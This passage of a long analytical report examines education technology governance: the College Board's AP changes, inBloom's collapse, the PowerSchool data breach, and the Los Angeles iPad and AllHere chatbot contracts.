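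Large customers can also pressure a vendor by threatening to leave. Michigan Public (2023) reported that on 13 February 2023 Governor Ron DeSantis suggested Florida might "reevaluate" its relationship with the College Board. His remark came after the February framework was published, so it cannot explain the cuts. But Florida was already a big market for AP, and the College Board had reason to worry about losing far more than one course.

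A vendor could sell different versions to different customers instead of giving way or losing one. AI companies face that choice when the federal government objects to their models' answers. With AP, separate versions would weaken the common exam. As a compromise, the December framework reserves a week in which each teacher must explore a topic of their choice, such as reparations or local history. But required topics can still deter a state. Arkansas officials had already said that the course might not count for high-school credit. Since the national launch in autumn 2024, a pupil's chance of taking it has therefore depended partly on the state.

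The College Board has since made other changes for everyone. In June 2025 it removed the race and ethnicity filters that colleges could use in Search and Connections. *Important Update to Our Search Program* cites the legal climate around race in admissions as the reason. The College Board consulted more widely on two AP courses that it is redesigning because of generative AI. The College Board (2026) said that it had gathered the views of thousands of teachers between April 2025 and June 2026, ranging from enthusiasm to outright opposition. The new versions start in 2027–28, and the teachers who opposed the changes will have to teach them or stop offering the course.

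## inBloom and PowerSchool: student records held in one system

School records can cover a pupil's grades, attendance, discipline, health and family income from kindergarten to graduation, far more than the College Board asked for on exam day. Giving one organisation access to many districts' data makes useful software easier to build, but a single mistake can then expose the records of millions of children. Americans argued about this risk in 2013, when a non-profit called inBloom offered to store pupils' records for whole states. Opposition from parents helped to close it within 14 months. PowerSchool, a company that sells record-keeping software to schools, attracted much less public argument until an intruder copied the records of millions of people in December 2024.

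### What inBloom would have stored

Most districts kept their data in several programs that could not exchange it. Attendance might be in one, test scores in another and reading exercises in a third. A firm that wanted to show a teacher all three on one screen had to build three connections, and repeat the work in the next district. inBloom planned to copy the records into one online database with a standard format, so that a firm could use one connection across districts. Teachers would see where a pupil was struggling and find lessons to match.

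The Gates Foundation and another philanthropy, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, gave the inBloom project $100 million. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), a study for the research institute Data & Society, traces the idea to Wireless Generation, an education software firm that had already helped build ARIS, an $80 million data system for New York City's schools. In 2012 the city's comptroller found that many teachers were not using ARIS as intended. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought 90 percent of Wireless Generation in 2010, while the firm was working on the early designs for inBloom.

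By January 2013 nine states with more than 11 million pupils had joined inBloom. Most planned to try the system in a few districts first, but New York wanted nearly all its districts to take part and made their federal Race to the Top money depend on it. According to an invitation to a parents' meeting in New York City, inBloom would hold names, addresses, photographs, test scores, family income, race, and detailed records of discipline, health and special education.

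inBloom promised that no outside company would see any of this unless a school district or state authorised it. That left the decision to officials, and parents had no formal part in it, since FERPA's school-official exception let districts share records without their consent.

Districts had little say over the design either. James Peterson, technology chief for the schools in Bloomington, Illinois, urged inBloom to let districts run their own copies of the system. He recalled being told, "We're not going to have 50 instances of inBloom around the country." The founders had described inBloom as something the states would develop together, but a state that disliked the central database could do little except leave.

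### From nine states to none

inBloom launched in February 2013. Louisiana withdrew in April, after conflicting reports that its districts were identifying pupils by their Social Security numbers in data sent to inBloom. In May it emerged that Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware had no plans to share pupils' data, and North Carolina's only pilot district dropped out in August. Jefferson County in Colorado, one of the keenest pilots, left in November after voters elected a school board majority that opposed the project.

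New York, which had about a quarter of the original 11 million pupils, stayed longest. It had the best-organised opponents, led by Leonie Haimson of the campaign group Class Size Matters, who had opposed the project since 2011. About 40 districts asked the state to let them out, even if they lost federal money. Twelve parents sued, but a judge dismissed their case in February 2014. Parents' lobbying succeeded weeks later, when the legislature added a clause to the state budget that banned the state from giving identifiable pupil data to a system of this kind. inBloom announced its closure in April.

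### Why inBloom failed

Bulger and colleagues interviewed 18 people between October 2015 and December 2016. Most were state or district officials, software company staff, or former employees of inBloom and the Gates Foundation. Only Haimson and a New York mother who had come to support the project took part as parents or parent campaigners. The interviewees were probably more sympathetic to inBloom than the public was. Bulger and colleagues disclose that Data & Society had previously received Gates money and that McCormick had worked for a contractor with a $31 million deal on New York's data portal.

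Many of them blamed poor communication. New York's spokesman kept asking for examples of how a teacher would use the system but did not get enough. At public meetings, inBloom's supporters answered worried parents with legal and technical detail. The price was also unclear. Bulger and colleagues found quotes of $2 to $5 a pupil, while LaFave's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *The Logic of Mining Student Data*, gives $5 to $10.

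Jefferson County's experience is evidence against this explanation. Its officials trained teachers and made explanatory videos that other districts admired, and officers of the teachers' union spoke in favour of the project. Opponents still won the election, although anger over a proposed tax increase also influenced the result. The county's former superintendent later said that she should have spent a year on community meetings first. Better communication might have given inBloom more time, but it seems unlikely to have been enough.

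Distrust of the people behind the project seems at least as important. The Gates Foundation was already unpopular with opponents of the Common Core. News Corp was in the middle of a phone-hacking scandal in Britain, and it had hired Joel Klein, who ran New York City's schools when they commissioned ARIS, to lead its education business. Parents who could not inspect inBloom's intentions could still look at these records. The education technology writer Audrey Watters argued in Hack Education (2017) that their suspicion was perfectly rational, and that research had mostly not supported the claims for "personalized learning".

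Haimson objected that the study treated inBloom's benefits as given and its critics as irrational. In *Autopsy of inBloom Sparks Old Debates About Sharing Student Data* (Herold, 2017), Bulger replied that "not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen". That principle is reasonable for products people can refuse, but less convincing for children's health and discipline records, which parents had no right to keep out of the system. For those records, the sponsors should have had to show the benefit first.

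The size of the privacy risk is harder to judge. Opponents feared that companies would buy the data or that the data would damage children's prospects, but inBloom closed before anyone could test those fears. Michael Horn, an inBloom board member, argued in Education Next's *inBloom's Collapse Offers Lessons For Innovation In Education* that inBloom would have protected privacy far better than the "patchwork quilt" of makeshift systems that most schools used.

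He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have been right about the average risk. If 100 districts each held 20,000 pupils' records and each had a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, intruders would take an average of 100,000 records a year. If one well-defended store held all 2 million records and had a 1 percent chance of a breach, the average would fall to 20,000. But the worst single breach would grow from 20,000 records to 2 million. So parents who worried about a catastrophe and engineers who worried about the average could both have been reasoning correctly.

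Horn also blamed inBloom's costs. It had built an expensive system before it had paying customers, so it needed many of them quickly, but school districts buy slowly. The companies that already managed schools' records were unwilling to help. An expert whom Bulger and colleagues interviewed said they did not want inBloom standing between them and their customers' data.

### Four hundred bills and a pledge

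After inBloom, state legislators introduced more than 400 bills on student data. California approved the first of the new state privacy laws in September 2014. New York passed Education Law 2-d the same year and later used it against the College Board.

The new laws did little for years because states rarely enforced them. In January 2022 an intruder broke into the systems of Illuminate Education, whose software tracks pupils' progress, and exposed the data of millions of pupils. In November 2025 the company settled with the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York for $5.1 million. This was the first enforcement of California's and Connecticut's student privacy laws, which were 11 and nine years old, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). Illuminate must now remind districts to review the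 data it stores for them, including what they could delete, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement* explains.

The industry responded to inBloom with the Student Privacy Pledge, which the Future of Privacy Forum and a software trade association launched in October 2014. Companies that signed promised not to sell pupils' personal information, use it to target advertisements, or keep it longer than its educational purpose required. By January 2017 the pledge had 323 signatories.

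The Pledge had no enforcement body, and a *New York Times* reporter found security lapses at some of the companies that had signed it. The Pledge could still have some legal effect, since a regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception. The forum removed Illuminate from the list of signatories only after the company's data had been breached. The forum has since retired the Pledge.

### How the intruder reached PowerSchool's records

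PowerSchool's main product is a *student information system*, the database where a district keeps enrolment, attendance, grades and health notes. K-12 Dive reported that the company's online products served more than 55 million students and 17,000 customers in over 90 countries when PowerSchool disclosed a breach in January 2025.

Each PowerSchool customer had its own database, whereas inBloom had planned a single store. But PowerSource, a support website that PowerSchool's technicians used to enter customers' databases and fix problems, gave access to all of them. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) is the most detailed public account of what went wrong there.

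The intruder logged in to PowerSource with the login details of a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States. PowerSchool never found out how the intruder had obtained them. The student information system required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, but PowerSource did not. PowerSchool's policy required this check on every system that supported it. PowerSource gave access to all the other systems, but the policy did not cover it because it was too old to support the check.

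From PowerSource, the intruder could enter the database of any customer that had set remote support to "always on". An automated script then copied two tables from each database, one of students and one of educators. Customers controlled the remote support setting and could have let technicians in only when they needed help. This was one of the few ways a school board could have stopped the theft without PowerSchool's agreement.

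Somebody had already used the same login to enter PowerSource, possibly several times, between 16 August and 17 September 2024. PowerSchool missed this, partly because it kept its activity logs for only a limited period. It learned of the theft on 28 December, when a ransom demand arrived by email, and told its customers on 7 January.

### How many people, and why so many

The largest figures come from the hackers, who claimed to have data on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million staff from 6,505 districts, according to SC Media's *Over 70M purportedly compromised in PowerSchool hack*. They may have been repeating PowerSchool's marketing, since the company said on its website at the time that it served more than 60 million students. Officials have published smaller but firmer counts, including those in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Demands Accountability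 from PowerSchool over 2024 Data Breach* (2025) and from the Texas Attorney General.

| Place | People affected | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | About 5.2 million, of whom 3.86 million were in Ontario | Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario |
| North Carolina | Nearly 4 million | North Carolina Department of Justice |
| Texas | More than 880,000 | Texas Attorney General |

These places alone account for about 10 million people, many of whom had left school long before the breach. The Toronto board had data stolen on 1.48 million students, more than New York City, the largest American district, was teaching in 2013. Global News reported that Toronto's records went back to 1985 and those of the neighbouring Peel board to 1965. In Newfoundland and Labrador, pupils' records went back to 1995.

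Schools have good reason to keep some facts about former pupils, such as transcript grades, but much less reason to keep their medical details in a database that support staff can reach over the internet. In Ontario, the commissioner found that some boards had collected sensitive information they did not need and had no working schedule for deleting what they no longer used. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the education department had stored the health-plan numbers of 244,917 current and former students without legal authority, according to *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026).

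Neither the school boards nor PowerSchool had much incentive to delete old records. Keeping one causes a board almost no trouble unless somebody steals it, while deleting the wrong one can cause trouble at once. *IPC Rules*, by the law firm Lerners, notes that some boards' contracts did not say when PowerSchool should destroy data. Deletion is the only protection that does not depend on the vendor's security, and customers largely control it.

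### The ransom and the lawsuits

PowerSchool paid a ransom, and in January 2025 it told a district that it believed the data would not be shared or made public, Education Week reported. On 4 May the Toronto and Peel boards, among others, received new demands over the same data. The hackers showed PowerSchool a video of the files being deleted and blamed the new demands on a rogue member. By November 2025 there was no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data. Ontario's commissioner advised boards to assume that the thieves might still use it, which seems sensible because the video does not rule out other copies.

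American prosecutors charged Matthew Lane, a student at a Massachusetts college, and he pleaded guilty. He had moved the data to a server he leased in Ukraine, and the ransom demand was about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution for this and an earlier extortion (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025).

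PowerSchool has faced milder consequences so far. Canada's federal privacy commissioner accepted the company's voluntary letter of commitment to strengthen its protections. Texas sued it in September 2025 for deceptive trade practices, citing its claim that its software met "the highest security standards". North Carolina opened an investigation. The law firm Hagens Berman brought a class action on behalf of an estimated 60 million students and families, and was still promoting the case in October 2026 (Hagens Berman, 2025, *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit*). PowerSchool's former shareholders, by contrast, can claim part of a $26.5 million settlement, but it concerns the company's sale to the investment firm Bain Capital, not the breach (Richards, 2026, *Claim your share of the $26.5M PowerSchool securities class action settlement*).

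Canada's provincial privacy commissioners mostly found fault with the schools, because provincial privacy law binds public bodies but not their vendors. CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) reported that Ontario's commissioner wrote that institutions "cannot outsource their accountability". The boards had contracted with PowerSchool separately, and some agreements were outdated or lacked terms on security, subcontractors or audits.

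Better contract terms would not have been enough. Newfoundland and Labrador's commissioner, Kerry Hatfield, also found weaknesses in the province's contract, but concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had promised. The education department had no adequate way to check whether PowerSchool was keeping those promises. England's exams authority had been in a similar position with ETS, although it had staff in ETS's office.

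### Did centralisation simply move to a private vendor?

Critics can argue that the campaign against inBloom achieved little, because pupils' records ended up with a few large companies anyway and the public lost an open, non-profit system that it could at least question. Bulger and colleagues come close to this view. They found that schools had turned to closed, proprietary products after 2014, and that inBloom's openness had made it easier to attack. According to Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017), Bulger also said that most current education technology would fail the checklist people had applied to inBloom.

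The evidence supports part of the argument, since closing inBloom did not keep pupils' records out of one vendor's reach. North Carolina's only pilot district rejected inBloom in August 2013, and 11 years later the PowerSchool breach affected more people in that state than in Ontario.

Companies like PowerSchool were already managing schools' records when inBloom arrived, which is why they saw it as a threat. inBloom would have added another copy of the data. If it had survived, an intruder could still have entered through PowerSource, and there would have been a second large target. There is also no sign that states left inBloom in order to sign with PowerSchool.

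The claim about scrutiny is stronger. inBloom had to defend itself at public meetings, in a mayoral race and before legislators, all before it held much data. Student information systems like PowerSchool's are routine office software, and districts renew the contracts without public argument. Even after the breach, public customers had trouble getting answers from PowerSchool. Many Ontario institutions told the commissioner that the company had given them incomplete information, and most said it had been reluctant to share any without assurances of confidentiality. PowerSchool at first described the subcontractor as a "former" one. After reading a draft of the commissioner's report, it said the person had still been working for it during the attack, which the commissioner could not confirm.

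PowerSchool's sale to Bain Capital closed on 1 October 2024, between the first unauthorised logins and the theft. A company without public shareholders generally has to disclose less, so outsiders may learn even less about PowerSchool in future.

Scrutiny did not improve inBloom, however, because its opponents wanted to stop it and its managers answered them badly. The Canadian commissioners have proposed more modest measures than a shared database or a ban. In *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2025), they called on their governments to strengthen schools' bargaining power with education technology companies and to help schools assess vendors' security. A province could negotiate one strong contract for all its boards, leave each board's records in a separate database,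 and require vendors' technicians to get a board's permission before entering its database.

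## Los Angeles schools: the iPad programme and the AllHere chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, has the size and bargaining power that Canada's privacy commissioners want for smaller school boards. Two of its ambitious technology purchases still failed. In 2013 it tried to buy every pupil an iPad loaded with lessons from Pearson, which also ran Texas's state tests at the time. In 2023 it hired a start-up called AllHere to build a chatbot named "Ed". The FBI investigated both deals, and the superintendents who had promoted them resigned.

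### An iPad for every pupil

Superintendent John Deasy announced in autumn 2012 that every pupil would get a tablet computer. He called it a civil rights issue, because poor children would get tools that only richer children had. The plan covered 650,000 iPads for pupils, teachers and administrators for $1.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The school board approved it 6–0 in June 2013 after little discussion. Deasy left the room because he owned 15 Apple shares, worth less than $8,000.

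Apple and Pearson won the tender jointly. The first contract was worth only about $30 million, but the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that about half of the eventual cost would go to whoever supplied the tablets and the lessons. The lessons were not ready, and teachers got only samples in the first year, so the district could not have run an acceptance test on the full product before signing. A senior official told a public meeting that the district would own the curriculum, but it had bought only a three-year lease.

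The first 47 schools received their iPads in autumn 2013. High-school pupils soon found that they could delete the security software and browse freely, and officials took the iPads back. Some schools locked them up for the rest of the year. Few teachers used the lessons. According to LA School Report, evaluators from the American Institutes for Research visited 245 classrooms and saw one teacher using them. Teachers complained of errors and missing mathematics problems, according to KPCC's *LAUSD iPad settlement now coming out of Pearson’s pocket*.

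### Emails before the bidding

Mónica Ratliff, a newly elected board member, spent a year examining the project. Her committee's 118-page report, which Education Week covered in September 2014, raised the possibility that someone had manipulated the bidding, even though Deasy had stepped aside while his staff scored the bids. It found that the original rules seemed to fit Apple's and Pearson's products better than any need the district had demonstrated. Officials changed important rules after the original ones had eliminated most competitors.

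In August 2014 the district released, possibly by mistake, emails from before the bidding in response to journalists' requests. Jaime Aquino, Deasy's top aide and a former executive at a Pearson affiliate, had written to Pearson that "we would have to make sure that your bid is the lowest one." He later said he was only explaining how bidding works. *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that the district eliminated most rival teams on factors other than price, so his explanation is incomplete and his advice on price probably did not decide the outcome. The newspaper added that the talks may have broken a district rule that employees must wait a year before working on contracts with a former employer.

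Although Aquino advocated for Pearson, in the same exchange he raised doubts, which proved justified, about whether the district could legally sign for lessons that it had not seen in final form and that the state had not approved.

Deasy filmed a promotional video for the iPad in December 2011, before he announced his plan, and personally pitched Apple on working with Pearson. The Pearson Foundation, whose conferences for state officials drew the attention of New York's attorney general, subsidised a training session at a poolside resort for 50 district employees and gave them free iPads, according to MPR News' *Crib notes for the LA School District iPad scandal* (2014). The iPad was the only tablet the district tested in its pilot.

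Buyers normally talk to vendors before a tender, and would struggle to write sensible requirements if they didn't. Deasy defended himself on those grounds, saying, "Of course I talk to people." But he had little or no contact with competing vendors, so the district learned about tablets mainly from the firms that later won. Stepping aside during the scoring could not undo that, because the favoured products had already influenced what the district asked for.

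Prosecutors looked at the deal twice. The county's district attorney closed a review in March 2014, five months before the emails became public, and district officials said that the loss of the vendors' scoring sheets had hampered the investigation. The FBI took 20 boxes of records from the district's headquarters in December 2014, two months after Deasy resigned under pressure. The federal inquiry ended without charges in February 2017, and the district's lawyer gave no reason when announcing this (Molnar, 2017, *Feds Drop Investigation Into Los Angeles District Over $1 Billion iPad Purchase*).

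Both men denied wrongdoing, and no evidence emerged that either had profited. But prosecutors were deciding whether anyone had committed a crime, not whether other vendors had a fair chance.

### The refund

Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, called the programme unaffordable and cancelled it. By April 2015 the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million, or about $612 each, for 120,400 iPads with Pearson's lessons (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*). This was fewer than a fifth of the number planned. The district demanded a refund for the lessons it had been unable to use.

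In September 2015 Cortines announced a $6.4 million settlement with Apple and another computer maker, Lenovo. Pearson turned out to be paying it, with $4.2 million in cash and $2.25 million to reimburse Lenovo for a credit to the district. Neither Pearson nor the district would explain how this came about. The settlement was about 9 percent of what the district had paid Apple, but the iPads still worked, so the district presumably recovered a larger share of the cost of the lessons alone.

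The district may have given up candour to reach the settlement. In April its lawyer had written that the district was "extremely dissatisfied" and that Apple and Pearson had failed to deliver what they promised. Afterwards, the district called the settlement an "amicable agreement" and blamed nobody.

### How AllHere won the chatbot contract

Alberto Carvalho became superintendent in February 2022, after 14 years running the schools in Miami-Dade County, Florida. He wanted every pupil to have an individual plan for academic progress and came to see an AI assistant as the way to deliver it. In June 2023 the board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million for AllHere to build one. The contract ran for two years from 1 July 2023, with three one-year renewal options, according to Peele, Márquez Rosales and Festerwald (2026), in *FBI Raid of L.A. Supe Carvalho’s Home, Office*.

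Two other companies bid, and under the district's rules a panel would have scored all three bids, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*. The campaign group PESP (2026) quotes the district as saying that AllHere was "most aligned" with its vision and was "an established educational technology company". The second claim was generous, since AllHere had been founded in 2016, by the former teacher Joanna Smith-Griffin, and mainly sold automated text messages encouraging absent pupils to return to school. An earlier customer, a Texas district, had paid it $49,390, LA School Report found.

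AllHere's largest earlier customer was Miami-Dade, which awarded it $1.89 million in October 2022. AllHere bid a month before Carvalho left, but the board voted eight months after he left, and he has denied any part in the award. At the vote, board member Lubby Navarro asked which other districts had worked with AllHere. The finance chief named Broward County, Los Angeles and New York City, according to the Miami Herald's *Probe involving ex-Dade schools chief has more South Florida ties, documents say*. Los Angeles had not yet approved its contract. Federal prosecutors later alleged that Smith-Griffin had falsely told investors in 2021 that New York City was a customer. Broward had been a customer, but under a seven-month contract for $48,000.

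A senior Los Angeles official later said that others had been fooled too, and pointed to AllHere's good press. This is partly fair. *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises an indictment alleging that Smith-Griffin told investors AllHere had earned $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. If that is true, professional investors also missed it, and a school district might well have done no better. But AllHere's lack of experience with AI was no secret, and the district could have checked it without seeing the company's accounts. Some of the best-known praise, including a place on *Time* magazine's list of leading education technology companies, came in April 2024, ten months after the board approved the contract.

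### What Ed sent with each question

Ed appeared on screen as an animated sun. Parents could ask it questions like "what grade does my child have in math?", and Carvalho said it would speak 100 languages. AllHere's leaders were proudest that it worked across dozens of the district's digital tools, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

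To answer such questions, Ed needed pupils' records. Under the contract, it would connect to the system that tracked special-education services and to the district's central database of attendance, grades, test scores and family information. AllHere did not have its own language model. Keierleber (2024) reported in *Whistleblower*, for the news site The 74, that the company's code sent each question and information about the pupil to a Microsoft AI service that worked with ChatGPT. The district had chosen AllHere through a tender, but another company's model processed the data.

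Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until it laid him off in April 2024, made three main complaints about this design. He said Ed put personal information into every prompt, even when the question didn't need it; shared prompts unnecessarily with other companies, which logged the data; and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia. In the code he showed The 74, a user who typed only "Hello" set off a request containing the pupil's grades and progress toward graduation. Whiteley said Ed also processed data on every child in a household, even when a parent asked about only one.

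Whiteley had a grievance against AllHere. The company had dismissed him, and he described it as abusive. No official body has published findings that confirm his account. The source code makes his technical claims more credible, but nobody has shown that anyone misused the data.

The district's replies did not fully answer Whiteley's complaint. It said AllHere was not authorised to store pupils' data outside the United States without written consent, but Whiteley had mainly objected to foreign servers processing it. The district also said AllHere had no direct connection to the central data store, although the contract said Ed should "seamlessly integrate" with it. The district's own AI guidelines, issued in April 2024, told staff not to put confidential information into AI tools. A tester who typed a greeting and read the outgoing request would probably have found the problem in minutes.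 Whiteley said the district had not audited enough to catch it.

The contract's privacy terms required AllHere to follow the district's information security policies and required the chatbot, Ed, to discourage families from typing in personal details. The second requirement gave little protection if the software itself added those details.

### Switched off within three months

Carvalho launched Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event with California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. He said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils in 101 schools, but only a few schools tried it, each with a sample of pupils and parents. On 14 June AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district said that Smith-Griffin had left the company.

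The district gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. In late June a spokesperson said that Ed would continue to serve families. In early July a spokesperson said that the district had unplugged the chatbot on 14 June, according to Keierleber (2024), in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*. The 74 asked for proof of that date and got no answer. A web portal that had come with Ed stayed in use, and the district promised to restore the chatbot only once people were again involved in supervising it.

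AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August. Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*, reported from the hearing that the company had $18,000 in savings and one laptop, and that Smith-Griffin would not hand over the laptop's password. AllHere's remaining executive listed the $2.88 million left to pay on the Los Angeles contract as an asset, then conceded that the company could not collect it because it had not done the work.

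Unlike a frontier model provider, which loses little when one district leaves, AllHere depended heavily on Los Angeles. The district said it had paid AllHere about $3 million, and the company's gross revenue for all of 2023 was $2.4 million. The district had little power over AllHere once the company had no money and almost no staff, though a vendor this dependent on one customer should be easy to influence. Customers suing PowerSchool have at least some prospect of payment.

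Under the contract the district owned the chatbot, but this helped less than the district had hoped. A spokesperson said that Ed "belongs to Los Angeles Unified and is for Los Angeles Unified," though the bankrupt company still listed chatbot source code among its own assets. The district would also receive a 2 percent royalty if other districts used the chatbot, but only one, Weehawken in New Jersey, had sought to use the platform. Owning a chatbot is of limited use without engineers who understand it, and Whiteley described this one as "broken."

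The district says it was not financially harmed because it received services and products worth the $3 million. This claim is hard to check because the district had not released the invoices when The 74 wrote about them in March 2026.

Miami-Dade's losses are easier to see. The district paid AllHere about $1.6 million and held back about $200,000 when the trouble became public, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. It blocked the vendor within a week of the furloughs, held a formal hearing in September and barred AllHere from its contracts for three years. The ban has little practical effect on a bankrupt company, but the hearing put an official account on record. That account is disputed. An administrator told the hearing that a chatbot had been working with more than 3,000 users, while other officials told reporters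 that AllHere had never produced anything.

### What is known about the 2026 investigation

Federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin in November 2024 with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she defrauded AllHere's investors of nearly $10 million and spent some of it on her wedding and a house. She has pleaded not guilty. She is not charged with defrauding Los Angeles schools.

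Fifteen months later the FBI turned to the people around the Los Angeles contract. Debra Kerr, a sales consultant who had known Carvalho since his Miami years, had joined AllHere in 2022 as a part-time "chief growth officer" on $180,000 a year. She says that she helped to win the Los Angeles deal, and her son, who also worked for AllHere, says that he pitched it to the district's leaders. The facts that reporters have established are narrower than the headlines suggest:

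| Event | What is established | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| AllHere meeting, 18 January 2023 | Kerr invited Smith-Griffin and several district staff, five months before the board's vote | Whether the meeting took place, and what anyone discussed |
| Kerr's commission | She claimed about $630,000 from the bankrupt company | Whether AllHere owed it. The company had no invoices, and other files put the claim at $1.3 million |
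| FBI searches, 25 February 2026 | Agents searched Carvalho's home and office and Kerr's home in Florida | What crime they suspected. The supporting affidavit is sealed |
| Carvalho's departure | The board put him on paid leave on 27 February, and he resigned on 21 June | Whether he left under a settlement |

Carvalho has said that he had no role in choosing AllHere and that the company won through the legally required bidding. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, argue that the invitation calls his statements into question. The invitation does show that his friend could summon senior staff to district headquarters on a vendor's behalf. But the district invitees the article names worked in communications, marketing and fundraising, and Carvalho is not among them, so the evidence of influence on the bidding itself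 is thin.

The commission is also ambiguous. It was $630,000, about 10 percent of the contract, which an industry insider called unremarkable for someone with Kerr's connections. Even if such a payment is normal in the trade, it can trouble a public customer because it rewards personal access to officials. In the month Ed launched, AllHere had also hired a communications firm run by Carvalho's former Miami spokeswoman to advise both its own managers and Los Angeles's senior leadership.

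*LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) reports that several people who saw the search warrant confirmed that it concerned AllHere. On 10 March, Carvalho's lawyers said that he had always acted within the law and that prosecutors had presented no evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors had indeed presented none, but they rarely do before charging someone, so its absence is little indication of guilt or innocence. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Carvalho had been an outspoken critic of the Trump administration's immigration raids. However, the case against Smith-Griffin began before Trump returned to office.

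His resignation letter did not mention the searches. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr when he left. Smith-Griffin remained the only person charged over AllHere. Her lawyers and the prosecutors had postponed hearings three times in 2025, most recently in September, to discuss a possible "disposition" of the case, which often means a plea deal. The court file showed no activity between then and March 2026.

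### Why the first failure did not prevent the second

In the iPad programme's second year, the district began monitoring the tablets' security settings and let pupils take them home only once their school had met a five-part checklist, according to the American Institutes for Research's *LAUSD ITI Evaluation* (2015). Schools also had to complete a planning course and a technology check. Education Week (2015) reported that the evaluators saw steady progress in training and support, although some schools still waited until January or February for their devices. These were sensible improvements to how the district handed out hardware, but they did not address how it chose a vendor or tested software that did not yet exist.

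The AllHere contract was better than the iPad deal in some respects. It was far smaller, its first term was two years, and the district owned the product, whereas it had only leased Pearson's lessons. Officials may or may not have drawn these terms from the earlier failure, but the terms kept the loss to about $3 million.

But both projects started from a superintendent's vision, and neither had a well-defined problem to solve. A federal review of the iPad programme found that the district had no plan, goals or metrics for educational technology, according to LA School Report. Nine years later, experts told Education Week (2024) that the district did not seem to have clearly defined the problem that Ed, the AllHere chatbot, was meant to fix. Without such a definition, a panel has little basis for scoring bids except how well they match the vision, which was the reason the district gave for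 choosing AllHere.

Safeguards inside the tender also cannot catch what happens outside it. In both cases the superintendent kept a formal distance from the scoring, and the doubts concern contacts beforehand. Signed declarations may fail too. In a separate case, the district sued a former technology manager in 2026, alleging that she took $3 million in kickbacks from a contractor between 2018 and 2022 while scoring its bids and certifying that she had no financial ties to it. She and the contractor's executive have pleaded not guilty to related criminal charges. *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme* (Blume, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme came to light because a former district employee mentioned it to a colleague at a conference.

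Whiteley gave the district a similar chance. He said he had warned its officials, its inspector general and the state about Ed, and that nobody replied until The 74 published his account on 1 July 2024. The inspector general's staff interviewed him the next day. The office's reports to the board for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere.

The district also learned less from the chatbot than it had from the iPads. Ratliff's committee published its findings about a year after the iPad vote, while the programme was still running. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts that would finish in about three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024) reported in November that nothing further had emerged, and the Associated Press' *Los Angeles School Superintendent Placed on Paid Leave During Federal Probe* (2026) reported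 the same in March 2026. The 74 requested the bids and scoring records in September 2024, and 17 months later a paralegal replied to ask whether it still wanted them.

This is probably in large part because Ratliff was an elected board member with no stake in the iPad deal, while the task force depended on the superintendent whose project had failed. An inquiry is more likely to report if the board appoints it and sets its deadline.

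*Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the board responded to parents' complaints about technology by limiting classroom screen time in each grade. The limits reduce how much pupils use the district's software but do not change how the district chooses vendors.

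## Google in schools: Denmark, the Netherlands and American districts that ban AI

Most American school districts depend on Google, which, unlike AllHere, does not depend on any single district. About 80 percent of US classrooms have Chromebooks, Google's cheap laptops, according to a parents' lawsuit described in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). The basic version of its school software, Google Workspace for Education, is free, so an unhappy district has no payment to withhold. Danish and Dutch schools have nevertheless made Google rewrite its terms. American districts that turned against its AI in 2026 have won less so far, although they include the two largest in the country.

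### Why European schools answer for what Google does

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, divides responsibility for personal data between two roles. The *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and the *processor* handles it only on the controller's instructions. A school that gives its pupils Google accounts is the controller, and Google is supposed to be its processor.

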